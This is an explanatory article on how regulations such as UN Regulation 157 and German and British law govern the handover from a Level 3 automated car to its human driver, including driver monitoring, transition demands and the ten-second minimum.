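# Legal and regulatory design of human takeover in conditional automation

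## What conditional automation is and which laws govern the handover

In conditional automation, a car drives itself for part of a journey. The person in the driving seat may stop watching the road during that time, but must take over when the car issues a request, called a transition demand. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes this as Level 3 on the scale from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. The work that passes between the car and the person is called the dynamic driving task, and consists of continuously steering, braking, accelerating and responding to traffic.

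Most of the legal difficulty concerns the seconds after that demand, when the system is still driving and the person may be reading a novel. Lawmakers have to decide what the car must do in that interval, what the person must do, and who is responsible for a collision. For motorways, the technical rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS). These systems steer and control speed without driver input. National law determines the person's duties and who is responsible for a collision. Germany added its rules to the Road Traffic Act in 2017 and 2021, and Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

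### One motorway journey at three levels

Suppose a commuter joins a motorway, crawls through a jam, meets roadworks and leaves at an exit twenty kilometres further on.

In a Level 2 car, the driver has to watch the road the whole way. *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (Pforzheimer Zeitung, 2026) describes how a reporter for the news agency dpa tried out a Mercedes that repeatedly accelerated to 130 km/h, overtook and pulled back in while the driver's hands lay in his lap. The car was still Level 2 because the driver had to stay attentive and able to intervene. The level therefore depends on whether the driver has to keep watching, not on whether their hands are on the wheel.

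In a Level 3 car, the commuter can switch the system on in the jam and read. Under the United Nations regulation, a transition demand can arise from a planned event, which is known in advance, such as the exit, or from an unplanned one, such as the roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. So the commuter puts the book down at the roadworks, drives through them, and may then switch the system back on, in which case another demand comes before the exit. While the system is on, nobody is supervising the car, but the commuter has to stay in the seat, belted and able to respond.

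At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. Georges Massing, who heads driver assistance at Mercedes-Benz, said in an interview with Dickmann (2026) that you can sleep at Level 4, and that this raises the demands on the car's own fallback. A Level 4 system that could not handle roadworks, for example, would have to bring the car to a safe state whether or not anyone aboard could drive.

Official descriptions sometimes misplace the line between Level 3 and Level 4. Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport explains that a Level 4 car can stop itself safely if nobody reacts, "unlike in level 3". *Autonomes und automatisiertes Fahren auf der Straße* (2018), from the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), draws the same distinction. This is defensible as an account of the minimum for each level, but it is wrong about any car approved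 under Regulation 157. Paragraph 5.1.5 requires a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop, whenever the driver fails to resume control, though the car may simply stop in its own lane. The levels differ in that a Level 3 system is designed to rely on a person responding, with the automatic stop as a backup, while a Level 4 system is designed not to need that response.

Similar German and English terms can also refer to different levels. In German law, *hochautomatisiert* ("highly automated") means Level 3, while the ministry's English page uses "high automation" for Level 4. When BMW Group (2023) announced "highly automated driving" for its 7 Series, it meant Level 3.

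### Who makes the rules

Three kinds of rule meet in a handover, and different bodies write them.

Technical rules determine whether a manufacturer may put the car on the market, through type approval, the official confirmation before sale that a vehicle model meets the requirements. The main source of these rules for automated cars is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose specialist groups do the drafting. The European Union refers to many of these UN rules in its own law. According to the German government's evaluation report, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), EU law leaves member states no room to write their own technical rules for cars. National authorities still issue the approvals, such as the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) in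 Germany. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

Traffic rules, which national legislatures make, determine whether a driver may look away, for what purposes, and how promptly he or she must respond. Liability rules, which come from national statutes and courts, determine afterwards who pays for damage and whom the state may punish. In practice they depend heavily on the traffic rules. The Bundesregierung describes the German amendments of 2017 as setting the conditions under which a driver may turn away from the road without being accused of negligence. A driver who does the same with only an assistance system may still be negligent. Britain instead gives the user-in-charge, the person who could control the car but is not doing so while it drives itself, immunity from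 prosecution for how it drives.

Several laws can apply when a driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. National traffic law determines whether the driver may watch it. Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to build the car so that the film stops as soon as the system issues a transition demand. If the driver then picks up a phone instead of taking the wheel and someone is hurt, liability law applies.

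The regulation deliberately does not govern driver conduct. Its introduction states that its measures do not affect national rules on how drivers use these systems, which a separate UN body, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), was still discussing when WP.29 drafted the text. The regulation also belongs to a 1958 agreement on technical requirements for vehicles. It applies to manufacturers and approval authorities and is enforced by refusing or withdrawing an approval, so it does not penalize a driver who ignores a warning. As a result, one approval is valid in dozens of countries, but the driver's duties can change when the car crosses a border. The regulation also requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country in which it is driving.

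### From the Vienna Convention to the UN rules of 2026

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which underlies the national traffic rules, assumed that every moving vehicle has a driver who controls it. Levels 1 and 2 fitted that assumption, but Level 3 did not, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe it as inadmissible, or at least problematic, until the law changed. An amendment to Articles 8 and 39 took effect for Germany on 23 March 2016. Under the new paragraph 5bis of Article 8, a system that influences how a vehicle drives counts as compatible with the duty of control if it conforms to the international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment still required a driver but loosened the meaning of "control". A later amendment, Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement of a driver as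 satisfied while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with the technical rules and with the domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the territory of the state whose law allows it.

The instruments that govern the handover itself followed in this order:

| Date | Instrument | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2017 | German Road Traffic Act, sections 1a and 1b, in force | Let a driver turn away from the road while the car drives, with a duty to take over again |
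| 24 June 2020 | UN Regulation No. 157 adopted; in force 22 January 2021 | Set the first international technical rules for a Level 3 system, up to 60 km/h |
| 28 July 2021 | German Act on Autonomous Driving in force | Allowed vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas, under a technical supervisor |
| 4 January 2023 | 01 series of amendments to Regulation 157 in force | Raised the limit to 130 km/h and provided for lane changes |
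| 20 May 2024 | British Automated Vehicles Act receives Royal Assent | Created the user-in-charge and made a company answerable for how the car drives |
| 24 June 2026 | UN Regulation No. 185 adopted | Set general rules for automated driving systems, on and off the motorway |

Regulation 157 has continued to change since 2023. The treaty record lists notices of amendment up to 19 January 2026, and the Council of the EU included the regulation among those due for further changes at the WP.29 session of June 2026.

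That same session produced the last entry in the table. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption to 24 June, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the entry as number 185, covering buses and lorries as well as cars. The new rules matter for conditional automation because they provide for a fallback user, a person who must resume control when the system issues a request, although headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presented them as a law for robotaxis.

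The two German entries cover different kinds of driving. The 2017 amendments apply to a driver who reads in a traffic jam and takes over at roadworks. The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving applies to vehicles that travel without a driver, such as shuttles and delivery vehicles, and replaces the driver with a technical supervisor outside the vehicle. The first Level 3 car received its German approval at the end of 2021, a few months after the Act took effect, but the Act was not what made that approval possible.

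Whether the 2017 wording applies depends more on the driver than on the SAE level. It covers "highly or fully automated" functions, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages concluded that this includes Level 4, as long as someone sits in the driving seat and still has a duty to take over. Some legal writers at the time thought the wording gave certainty only for Level 3. The research service's reading is stronger, because the text and the legislative materials both name the two levels.

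### The cars, and their withdrawal

Honda was first with a Level 3 car. Japan changed its law with effect from April 2020, its transport ministry approved a Honda with a Level 3 function for traffic jams, and Honda announced the launch for March 2021. In July 2021, Fortune (2021) still called the Honda Legend a rare exception in a market of Level 2 systems. The German government knew of no application for approval as late as April 2021, almost four years after parliament had allowed such cars.

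Mercedes-Benz obtained the first German approval, for its Drive Pilot system, at the end of 2021. It sold the system in the S-Class and the electric EQS, and took it to California and Nevada two years later. BMW followed in spring 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series. In February 2026, heise's *Autonomous Driving* listed these as the only Level 3 systems offered in Germany. BMW's works at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's at up to 95 km/h.

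Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class in January 2026, and BMW dropped its system with the facelift of the 7 Series that spring. The Pforzheimer Zeitung confirmed in November that neither revised car offers Level 3. Honda has also dropped its system, according to CarExpert. Stellantis, the group behind Jeep and Ram, never sold one. S&P Global (2026) reports that the group shelved its programme in 2025 because of cost, the complexity of validation and limited consumer interest.

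BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said the reason was that demand was too low for the company to make a profit. Details reported by BMWBlog make that plausible. The option cost €5,110 in Germany and did not work in roadworks, in rain, below 3°C or above 60 km/h. The Level 2 system that replaces it costs €1,450 in BMW's iX3 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep paying attention.

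Mercedes gave similar reasons and added a legal one, telling WardsAuto that certification in the United States is still done state by state. The law is a less convincing explanation in Germany, at least for speed, because Regulation 157 had allowed 130 km/h since January 2023 and neither manufacturer's system came close to that. Some of the expense does come from the handover. A car that must cope with its own failures until the driver takes over needs backups for its vital parts, and WardsAuto names fully redundant steering, braking and power as the main addition Mercedes would need to bring its present Level 2 hardware to Level 3.

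It is unclear whether Mercedes and BMW will bring back Level 3. Massing told Dickmann in June 2026 that Mercedes was not giving it up and was working on a version for up to 130 km/h, in more kinds of weather. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, had said Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, in production cars after 2030. The June interview deserves more weight because it gives Massing's answers at length, while the November article quotes Burzer only as saying that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs. The article also gives Drive Pilot's top speed as 64 km/h, which was the American limit, not the German one. Still, the article is more recent, and Mercedes may have changed its plans over the summer. BMW says only that it will return to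 higher levels of automation once it sees a business model that works.

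## How the car checks that the driver can take over and has done so

A Level 3 system relies on the driver to take over when asked, so the car must keep checking that the driver can. When the driver takes the wheel, the car must check again, because someone can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Regulation 157 sets a different test for each check. While the system is on, the driver must be available, which means present, belted and able to respond to a transition demand. At the handback, the driver must be attentive, which mostly means looking at the road. A driver reading a novel is available but not attentive, and may keep reading until the demand comes.

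Both tests are in section 6 of the consolidated text that the United Nations issued in March 2023. Later amendments deal mostly with other things. Supplement 4, which WP.29 adopted in June 2025, is the most relevant because it changes the wording on the system's status after an engine start, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, the three supplements before it concern data flags, cross-references and electromagnetic interference. Another supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, covers manufacturers' safety management and consultation between approval authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

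### Before the system switches on

The system may start driving only after the driver deliberately activates it, and only if the seven conditions in paragraph 6.2.3 are met. The driver must be available and in the seat with the belt fastened. The system must have passed its self-check and have no failure that affects its safety or function. It must be able to handle the weather and the road. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The data recorder (DSSAD) must be working, because without it nobody could establish afterwards who was driving.

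Most of these conditions keep the system from starting a drive that it could not finish or hand back. The deliberate action instead guards against what engineers call mode confusion, in which the driver believes that the car is in one mode when it is in another. In the dangerous case, a driver wrongly thinks the system is on and lets go of the wheel, so nobody is steering. The Bundesregierung names avoiding mode confusion as one of the principles behind the regulation.

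Several smaller rules serve the same purpose. In the 2023 text, the system is off each time the engine starts, except when the engine restarts after an automatic stop at a standstill. An active system must show a symbol, such as a steering wheel marked "A" or "AUTO", and a second indication that the driver can notice without looking straight at it. If the driver tries to switch the system on when it is unavailable, the car must display that it is unavailable.

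The conditions continue to apply after activation. If one is no longer met, the system must immediately issue a transition demand, unless the regulation provides otherwise, as it does for a sleeping driver.

### While the car is driving

Checking that the driver is present is simple. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles, the system issues a transition demand without a preliminary warning. The one-second allowance presumably prevents a demand when a driver briefly lifts himself to reach a back pocket. Omitting the warning makes sense because somebody climbing into the back cannot take over, however alert he is.

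Availability is harder to check because the car has to infer it. Under paragraph 6.1.3.1, the driver is treated as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Examples in the regulation include input to a control that only the driver can use, blinking, eye closure, and "conscious head or body movement". If the system cannot detect two such signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning, which continues until the driver takes appropriate action or a transition demand replaces it. The system must issue that demand once the warning has lasted 15 seconds.

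Requiring two signs protects against being misled by one. A bump in the road can move the driver's head, which is probably why the movement has to be conscious, and a driver may touch a control by accident. If the car can monitor fewer than two signs, for example because the driver is holding a newspaper in front of his face, it must start the warning immediately, without a 30-second wait.

The manufacturer chooses which signs the car uses to judge whether the driver can take over. It must justify their number, combination and timing with documented evidence. A technical service, the testing body that examines the car for the approval authority, assesses that evidence. The regulation's paragraph on these signs does not set how long eyes must stay closed before the driver counts as asleep, or how often the monitor may be wrong. Two approved cars could therefore treat the same dozing driver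 differently, as long as neither relies on a sign more than 30 seconds old.

### A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h

The table shows how far the car could travel with the driver asleep before it begins to stop. It assumes the slowest case that the paragraph allows, in which the system registers two signs of availability just as the driver falls asleep and none after that. It gives distances at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, and at 95 km/h, the top speed of Mercedes's Drive Pilot.

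| Time since the last signs | What happens | Distance at 130 km/h | Distance at 95 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The signs expire and the warning starts | 1,083 m | 792 m |
| 45 seconds | Latest moment for the transition demand | 1,625 m | 1,188 m |
| 55 seconds | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre after that demand | 1,986 m | 1,451 m |

So the car can travel about 2 km before it begins the manoeuvre that will stop it.

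The limit for issuing the demand is 45 seconds. Availability is one of the conditions for activation, and a lapsed condition normally triggers an immediate demand, which would come at 30 seconds. But that rule applies only where the regulation does not provide otherwise, and here it provides for a 15-second warning.

It is a maximum, though, and a good system should be much faster. The regulation allows the system to class the driver as unavailable "at any time", so a car that tracks eyelids could start its warning after a few seconds of closed eyes. The ten seconds after the demand are a minimum, so the manoeuvre may start later than the table shows, although the system may slow the car in the meantime.

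The 45 seconds also run from the last signs that the system accepted, not from the moment the driver falls asleep. If the monitor wrongly classifies a lolling head as a conscious movement, that sign stays valid. Because a second sign is also required, the warning still starts on time unless the monitor gets another one wrong. A driver who stirs at the warning, is detected as available and dozes off again is a harder case, because paragraph 6.1.3.1 does not limit how often this may happen before the system has to issue a demand. The manufacturer's general duty to guard against foreseeable misuse might cover a driver who keeps doing this on purpose, but it applies less well to one who is simply exhausted.

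While the car travels those two kilometres with a sleeping driver, the system is still driving and must still avoid collisions. If roadworks appear after 20 seconds, it must issue a demand as soon as it detects them, whatever the availability monitor has found, and begin to stop the car if nobody responds. The monitor limits how long the car travels with that automatic stop as its only fallback.

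### Whether sensors can recognise a drowsy or absorbed driver

Sleep is a realistic problem at Level 3. The Bundesregierung reviewed simulator studies in which people sat through long, monotonous automated drives with nothing else to do. Just under half of them became tired after about half an hour, and about a quarter showed strong signs of tiredness or briefly fell asleep. The tired drivers also took over worse than the alert ones, braking too hard, choosing poor lines and crashing more often. In a test-track study that measured brain activity in a car that only appeared to drive itself, the increase in tiredness peaked after about 20 minutes on average.

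In another simulator study, participants who had already reached a set level of tiredness grew more tired if they sat idle, but not if they had a secondary activity. On the test track, motivating activities reduced the increase in tiredness. A film may therefore keep a driver available, even though the driver loses track of the traffic while watching it. A monitor that classified every absorbed driver as unavailable would discourage activities that keep some of them awake.

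The monitor must therefore tell a drowsy driver from an absorbed one, and many of the usual measures do not help. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of takeover readiness, points out that measures based on steering, pedals and lane position typically capture behaviour only after the driver has regained control. Gaze tracking works earlier and can detect that the driver's eyes are off the road. At Level 3, however, the driver is allowed to look away, so this alone cannot distinguish a driver who is reading from one who is nodding off.

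The evidence on drowsiness is more encouraging. *When Context Dominates* cites recent work in which machine learning applied to physiological signals effectively detected drowsiness, fatigue and stress, and describes a shift towards combining such signals with observed behaviour. *Driver-Net* (2025) proposes fusing images from several cameras to judge drivers' readiness in Level 3 cars, and describes computer vision as a promising way to do so. This work supports the regulation's use of more than one sign, as does the German report's recommendation that monitors measure several aspects of the driver's state. It gives weaker support to the idea that a car can tell how deeply a driver is absorbed, because open eyes and a moving head suggest that a person is awake but reveal little about how quickly they could understand what is happening on a motorway.

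The research also fits the regulation poorly. Two criteria must "individually" show that the driver is available, so, read literally, a single readiness score would count as one criterion even if it were calculated from several cameras. *Driver-Net* also envisages a minimum risk manoeuvre when the system judges the driver unprepared, but under Regulation 157 that judgement can lead only to a warning and a transition demand. Even if the system had established with certainty that the driver was unconscious, the car would have to wait ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there was a severe failure.

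Sensors of this kind are becoming common. *Driver-Net* reports that systems that warn of driver distraction become mandatory by 7 July 2026. Those systems are meant for drivers who should be watching the road, but a Level 3 monitor must also assess drivers who don't have to watch it.

### Screens and phones when the demand comes

Once the system issues a transition demand, the car moves from checking that the driver is available to getting the driver's attention. To do this, it must escalate its warnings within four seconds and stop any film playing on the built-in display. The film must also stop if the driver switches the system off without a demand.

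The rule guards against drivers who hear the warning but keep watching the film. The stopped film is also a hard-to-miss signal, because the driver is already looking at the screen. And the rule prevents the film from playing on after the handback, when the driver has to watch the road again.

The rule covers only "on-board displays", so it does not apply to a hand-held phone. The car cannot control a phone or pause a game on it. Holding a phone does not make the driver unavailable either, because a person scrolling through messages still blinks and moves. National traffic law determines whether the driver may hold a phone, though the UN forum WP.1 has since adopted a resolution on when activities other than driving may be acceptable. CLEPA's *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules* describes the resolution as a reference for states, manufacturers and drivers.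 The resolution covers availability, attention and driver education, and may influence national rules.

The attentiveness test later addresses part of the problem. A driver who responds to the takeover demand by resting one hand on the wheel while still looking at his phone has not yet taken over.

### Which inputs switch the system off

The regulation distinguishes between overriding the system and deactivating it. An override means that the driver's input takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system remains active. Deactivation ends automated driving. The difference matters most when the driver uses a pedal without holding the wheel:

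| What the driver does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steers with enough force while holding the wheel | System switches off |
| Holds the wheel and overrides by braking or accelerating | System switches off |
| Presses a pedal firmly enough without holding the wheel | System stays on and issues a transition demand |
| Operates the indicator | System stays on and issues a transition demand |
| Uses the off switch while in control of the steering | System switches off |
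| Takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand | System switches off only if the driver is attentive |

If a pedal alone switched the system off, a driver startled into braking would leave the car with nobody steering. The regulation's introduction blurs this distinction by stating that the driver can "override" the system at any time. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed replacing the word with "deactivate", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The new word would fit the idea of taking back control better, but it is not quite accurate either, because the system may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed. The system may also reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a sudden swerve towards the next lane.

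The off switch needs protection against accidental use, and the regulation suggests a long press, a double press or two inputs at the same time. The car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering, for example by placing the switch on the wheel. The regulation is better read as letting the switch work during a transition demand, because paragraph 5.4.4.1 expressly counts using it as a response to the demand. Paragraph 6.2.5.2 leaves the switch out of its list of the "only" inputs that work then, but that list applies in addition to the paragraph on the switch.

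Attentiveness matters most in the last row of the table. The system has to confirm that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or is making head movements directed mainly towards the driving task. A manufacturer may use other criteria if they are equally safe. The check guards against a driver who hears the alarm and grabs the wheel by reflex before looking up.

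A driver who looks only straight ahead passes the test, even without knowing whether a lorry is alongside. This is a weakness because drivers in a German study on public motorways did not adequately check their mirrors or look over their shoulders before and during a takeover, the Bundesregierung reports. The researchers recommended that the car help with the traffic behind.

Some ways of deactivating the system also do not include the test. A driver who holds the wheel and brakes harder than the system is braking switches it off, wherever he is looking. For steering, the force and duration needed must vary with criteria that include attentiveness. The regulation does not specify how, but it is sensible to require more from a driver who is looking elsewhere. These exceptions are defensible, since a driver who has seen a danger that the system has missed should not have to pass a camera check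 before taking over. However, they mean that a completed handback does not prove the driver was looking at the road.

After deactivation, the car must not automatically switch to a function that continues to steer or control its speed. Otherwise the commuter at the roadworks could take the wheel, feel the car still following its lane and go back to the book, even though the car would now only be assisting. That would be dangerous because, under UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, such systems never replace the driver, who remains responsible for control.

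The car must signal that the system is off, and must add a sound if the preceding takeover demand did not include one. It may fade out its steering support so that the driver gets used to the wheel. Emergency braking and stability control stay on. The driver can still switch on an assistance system deliberately, since only an automatic change to one is banned.

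## The transition demand: triggers, warnings and the ten-second minimum

Regulation 157 calls the duration of a transition demand the transition phase. Paragraph 5.4 covers when the demand must start and how the car must drive during it, and paragraph 6.4 covers what the driver must see, hear and feel. If nobody takes over, paragraph 5.4 lets the car begin the minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the demand starts. This minimum is easy to mistake for the time that the driver has to respond.

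### What starts a demand

The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control, but the regulation gives no complete list of them. The manufacturer declares the types of situation when it applies for approval. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) reads this as allowing them to differ between manufacturers, so one car may ask for a takeover in heavy rain while another drives on. The rules on timing are the same for every car:

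| Situation | When the system must issue the demand |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the commuter's exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over |
| Unplanned event, such as missing lane markings | As soon as the system detects it |
| Failure that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation's requirements | Immediately on detecting it |
| Collision after which national traffic rules require a response, such as stopping | After the collision, unless a demand is already under way |

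The driver can also cause a demand by dozing off, unbuckling, pressing a pedal without holding the wheel or operating the indicator.

The rule for planned events implies a minimum distance. Suppose the commuter is travelling towards the exit at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, and does not react. If the car keeps its speed for exactly ten seconds before starting the minimum risk manoeuvre, it covers 361 m. Braking to a standstill at 4 m/s², normally the maximum, takes another 163 m, so the demand has to start at least 524 m before the exit. Braking at 2 m/s² raises the distance to 687 m.

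The regulation sets no such distance for unplanned events, and it lists road construction as an example of one. But if the car's live map data already shows the roadworks, they better fit the definition of a planned event, and the car would have to be able to stop before reaching them. A car that relies on its sensors may detect the cones only 150 m ahead. To give the driver ten seconds before reaching them, it would have to average 54 km/h over that distance. From 130 km/h, it can do that only by braking hard immediately.

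A system that can change lanes should also avoid starting a lane change if a transition demand is already due during it. Otherwise the driver might have to take over between two lanes.

### From the first signal to the escalation

The demand must begin with an optical signal, together with a sound, a vibration or both. The indicator near the driver's line of sight that shows the system is on must change its appearance, for example by flashing or switching colour. Any flashing must be slow, to avoid alarming the driver unnecessarily. The car must also display a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and may add text.

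The car must escalate the transition demand within four seconds of its start and keep it escalated until the demand ends. By then, the demand must also include a constant or intermittent haptic warning, such as a vibration, unless the car is standing still. A shaking seat is harder to ignore than a chime or a light, which a driver could miss while wearing headphones or looking at a phone.

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* describes these signals as recommendations, but paragraph 6.4.1 of the current text makes an optical signal and at least one other kind compulsory from the start. The paper is right that manufacturers have a lot of freedom in how they use the signals. Sounds must be "loud and clear", but the regulation sets no volume and does not define how much stronger an escalated warning has to be. The manufacturer may also give these warnings priority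 over others in the car, and must declare the order of priority to the technical service.

As a small exception, if the driver causes the demand by unbuckling the seat belt, the car may use the second stage of its ordinary seat-belt reminder instead of a separate sound.

### Driving on during the demand

The system must keep driving throughout the transition phase, even if the driver has already looked up. It must also operate equipment that helps the driver resume control, such as the wipers, lights and windscreen demister.

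The car may slow down for safety, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because a queue blocks the lane. Below 20 km/h, the regulation also allows a haptic warning, presumably a short jolt of the brakes, to bring the car to a standstill. Once stopped, the car may stay where it is, but it must switch on its hazard lights within five seconds.

A demand ends only when the system is deactivated or the minimum risk manoeuvre starts. The system therefore cannot withdraw a demand just because the reason for it has gone. If the lane markings disappear and then return three seconds later, the driver still has to take over before switching the system back on. The same applies to a driver who knocks the indicator lever hard enough to trigger a demand. This is inconvenient, but it spares drivers from working out whether a warning that stopped by itself still applies.

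### What the ten seconds mean

If the driver does not respond by deactivating the system, the car must start the minimum risk manoeuvre, "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". Without this minimum, a manufacturer could have the car begin stopping in a motorway lane after three seconds, while the driver was still putting a book away. Manufacturers may allow more than ten seconds. The minimum does not restrict the driver, who may take over sooner and can still do so once the manoeuvre has begun.

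Ten seconds may be too short for some drivers. Paragraph 5.4.2 separately requires the system to start the demand early enough for a safe transition, without giving a number. A manufacturer whose drivers often needed 14 seconds could hardly meet that requirement just by waiting for ten. OICA, the international association of car makers, submitted a paper on how drivers' responses to takeover requests vary and what this implies for the transition rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

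Researchers also distinguish between the time drivers take and the time a system gives them. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, and uses "time budget" for the time available before the system disengages. The ten seconds are closer to a time budget, except that when they run out, a system approved under Regulation 157 keeps control while it brings the car to a stop.

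Regulation 157 binds manufacturers, so its ten-second minimum is not a deadline in liability law. A driver who takes over in the ninth second may still have reacted too slowly under national law. The British Act provides for its own transition period.

The regulation sets no latest moment for starting the manoeuvre. A manufacturer could wait 15 or 20 seconds, as long as the car remained safe in the meantime. A planned event limits the wait indirectly, because the car must be able to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, each extra second of waiting means starting the demand another 36 m earlier. For rain or missing lane markings, only general duties limit the wait, such as keeping the car free of unreasonable risk. This flexibility makes sense where the car can safely carry on, since giving a driver who is slow to respond a few more seconds is better than stopping on the motorway. However,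 a driver who changes cars cannot assume that the new one will wait as long as the old one.

GlobalAutoRegs mentions no change to the timing of the transition demand in its summaries of the four supplements to the March 2023 United Nations text.

### Severe failures

The car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. A severe system failure is a very improbable one that affects safe operation, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. The failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safety. A severe vehicle failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, would also affect a human driver.

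If a camera fails but the car can still drive safely, the system must issue a demand at once and allow the full ten seconds. If the car loses its main power supply, the regulation permits but does not require it to begin stopping straight away, since driving on for a few seconds may sometimes be safer. The manufacturer must declare which severe failures lead to an immediate manoeuvre. After such a failure, the system may no longer be able to meet all the regulation's requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible.

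### A stationary obstacle at 130 km/h and at 60 km/h

Suppose a car has broken down in the commuter's lane. The table compares the distance the commuter's car covers in ten seconds with the minimum detection range required of its sensors. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is taken as 5 m/s², the figure on which the regulation bases its detection ranges.

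| | At 130 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 361 m | 167 m |
| Minimum forward detection range | 150 m | 46 m |
| Time to reach the obstacle without braking | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |
| Braking distance at 5 m/s² | 130 m | 28 m |
| Time left before braking must begin | 0.5 s | 1.1 s |

At 130 km/h, a car that first detects an obstacle at 150 m and does not brake hits it after about 4.2 seconds, almost six seconds before the minimum risk manoeuvre could begin. To avoid the collision by braking at 5 m/s², it has to start within about half a second. Nobody can put down a book, look up and understand the situation in that time, so the system has to deal with the obstacle itself. At 60 km/h, a car that first detects the obstacle at 46 m has about a second to start braking, which is also far too short for a handover.

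Paragraph 5.2.4 requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it may operate. The ten-second rule does not delay this braking, because it applies only to the minimum risk manoeuvre. If the obstacle is the end of a traffic jam, the system may not need to issue a transition demand, since it can stop and drive off again with the queue.

The ranges in the table are minimums, and a manufacturer may fit sensors that detect obstacles further away. But the calculation assumes enough grip on the road. If a slippery surface halved the available deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car would need about 261 m to stop from 130 km/h, much more than the minimum range. The car must therefore reduce its maximum speed when the road is slippery or when bad weather shortens its sensors' range.

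Some obstacles appear within the detection range. If a load falls from a truck 80 m ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to brake at about 8.2 m/s² to stop in time. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, in which the car must use its full braking performance if necessary and may steer around the obstacle where appropriate. The regulation does not require the car to avoid every collision of this kind, but the system must not switch itself off in response, and it must continue to operate after the manoeuvre.

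Gail, Bartels and colleagues at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute gave the same reason for making the car respond by itself in *Development of Requirements for Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*. They wrote that a collision would often be inevitable by the time the driver had reacted, so a demand in such a situation would serve mainly as a warning. They also pointed out that an automated car can brake immediately because it does not have to wait for the driver to choose. Conventional emergency braking usually begins with warnings and partial braking, since the driver may prefer to steer around the obstacle.

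The ten seconds are therefore useful mainly when the car can keep driving safely for a while. Gail and colleagues give two examples, a missing lane marking and a sensor covered by a leaf. In these cases the car still has information about the road ahead and a path it has already planned, and it can gain time by slowing down moderately.

### How the drafters arrived at four seconds and ten

The four-second figure appeared in drafting papers on Level 2 systems long before Regulation 157. At that time, UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, allowed automatic steering only up to 10 km/h. A working group set up in 2015 was drafting conditions for higher speeds.

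In November 2015, Japan presented the group with a driving-simulator study by its National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory (NTSEL). GlobalAutoRegs' *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015) includes notes of the discussion. The Netherlands objected that the participants had known something would happen, so the measured times were probably minimums. Germany found the test very realistic because some drivers had been very drowsy, apparently from jet lag. These factors would affect the results in opposite ways, since people tend to react faster when they expect an event and more slowly when they are tired. Sweden asked why drivers had responded faster without a warning than with one, and Japan suggested that drivers relax when they expect the system to warn them. The chair concluded that two seconds should be the minimum and four seconds were appropriate.

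Japan proposed a transition time of two to four seconds, depending on factors such as whether the car was on a straight road, in a curve or about to collide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015). Sweden and the Netherlands also doubted the figures in another Japanese simulator study, and the Netherlands thought they might be too low. OICA replied that four seconds should be enough, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The group eventually agreed on four seconds in normal operation and an immediate warning in an emergency.

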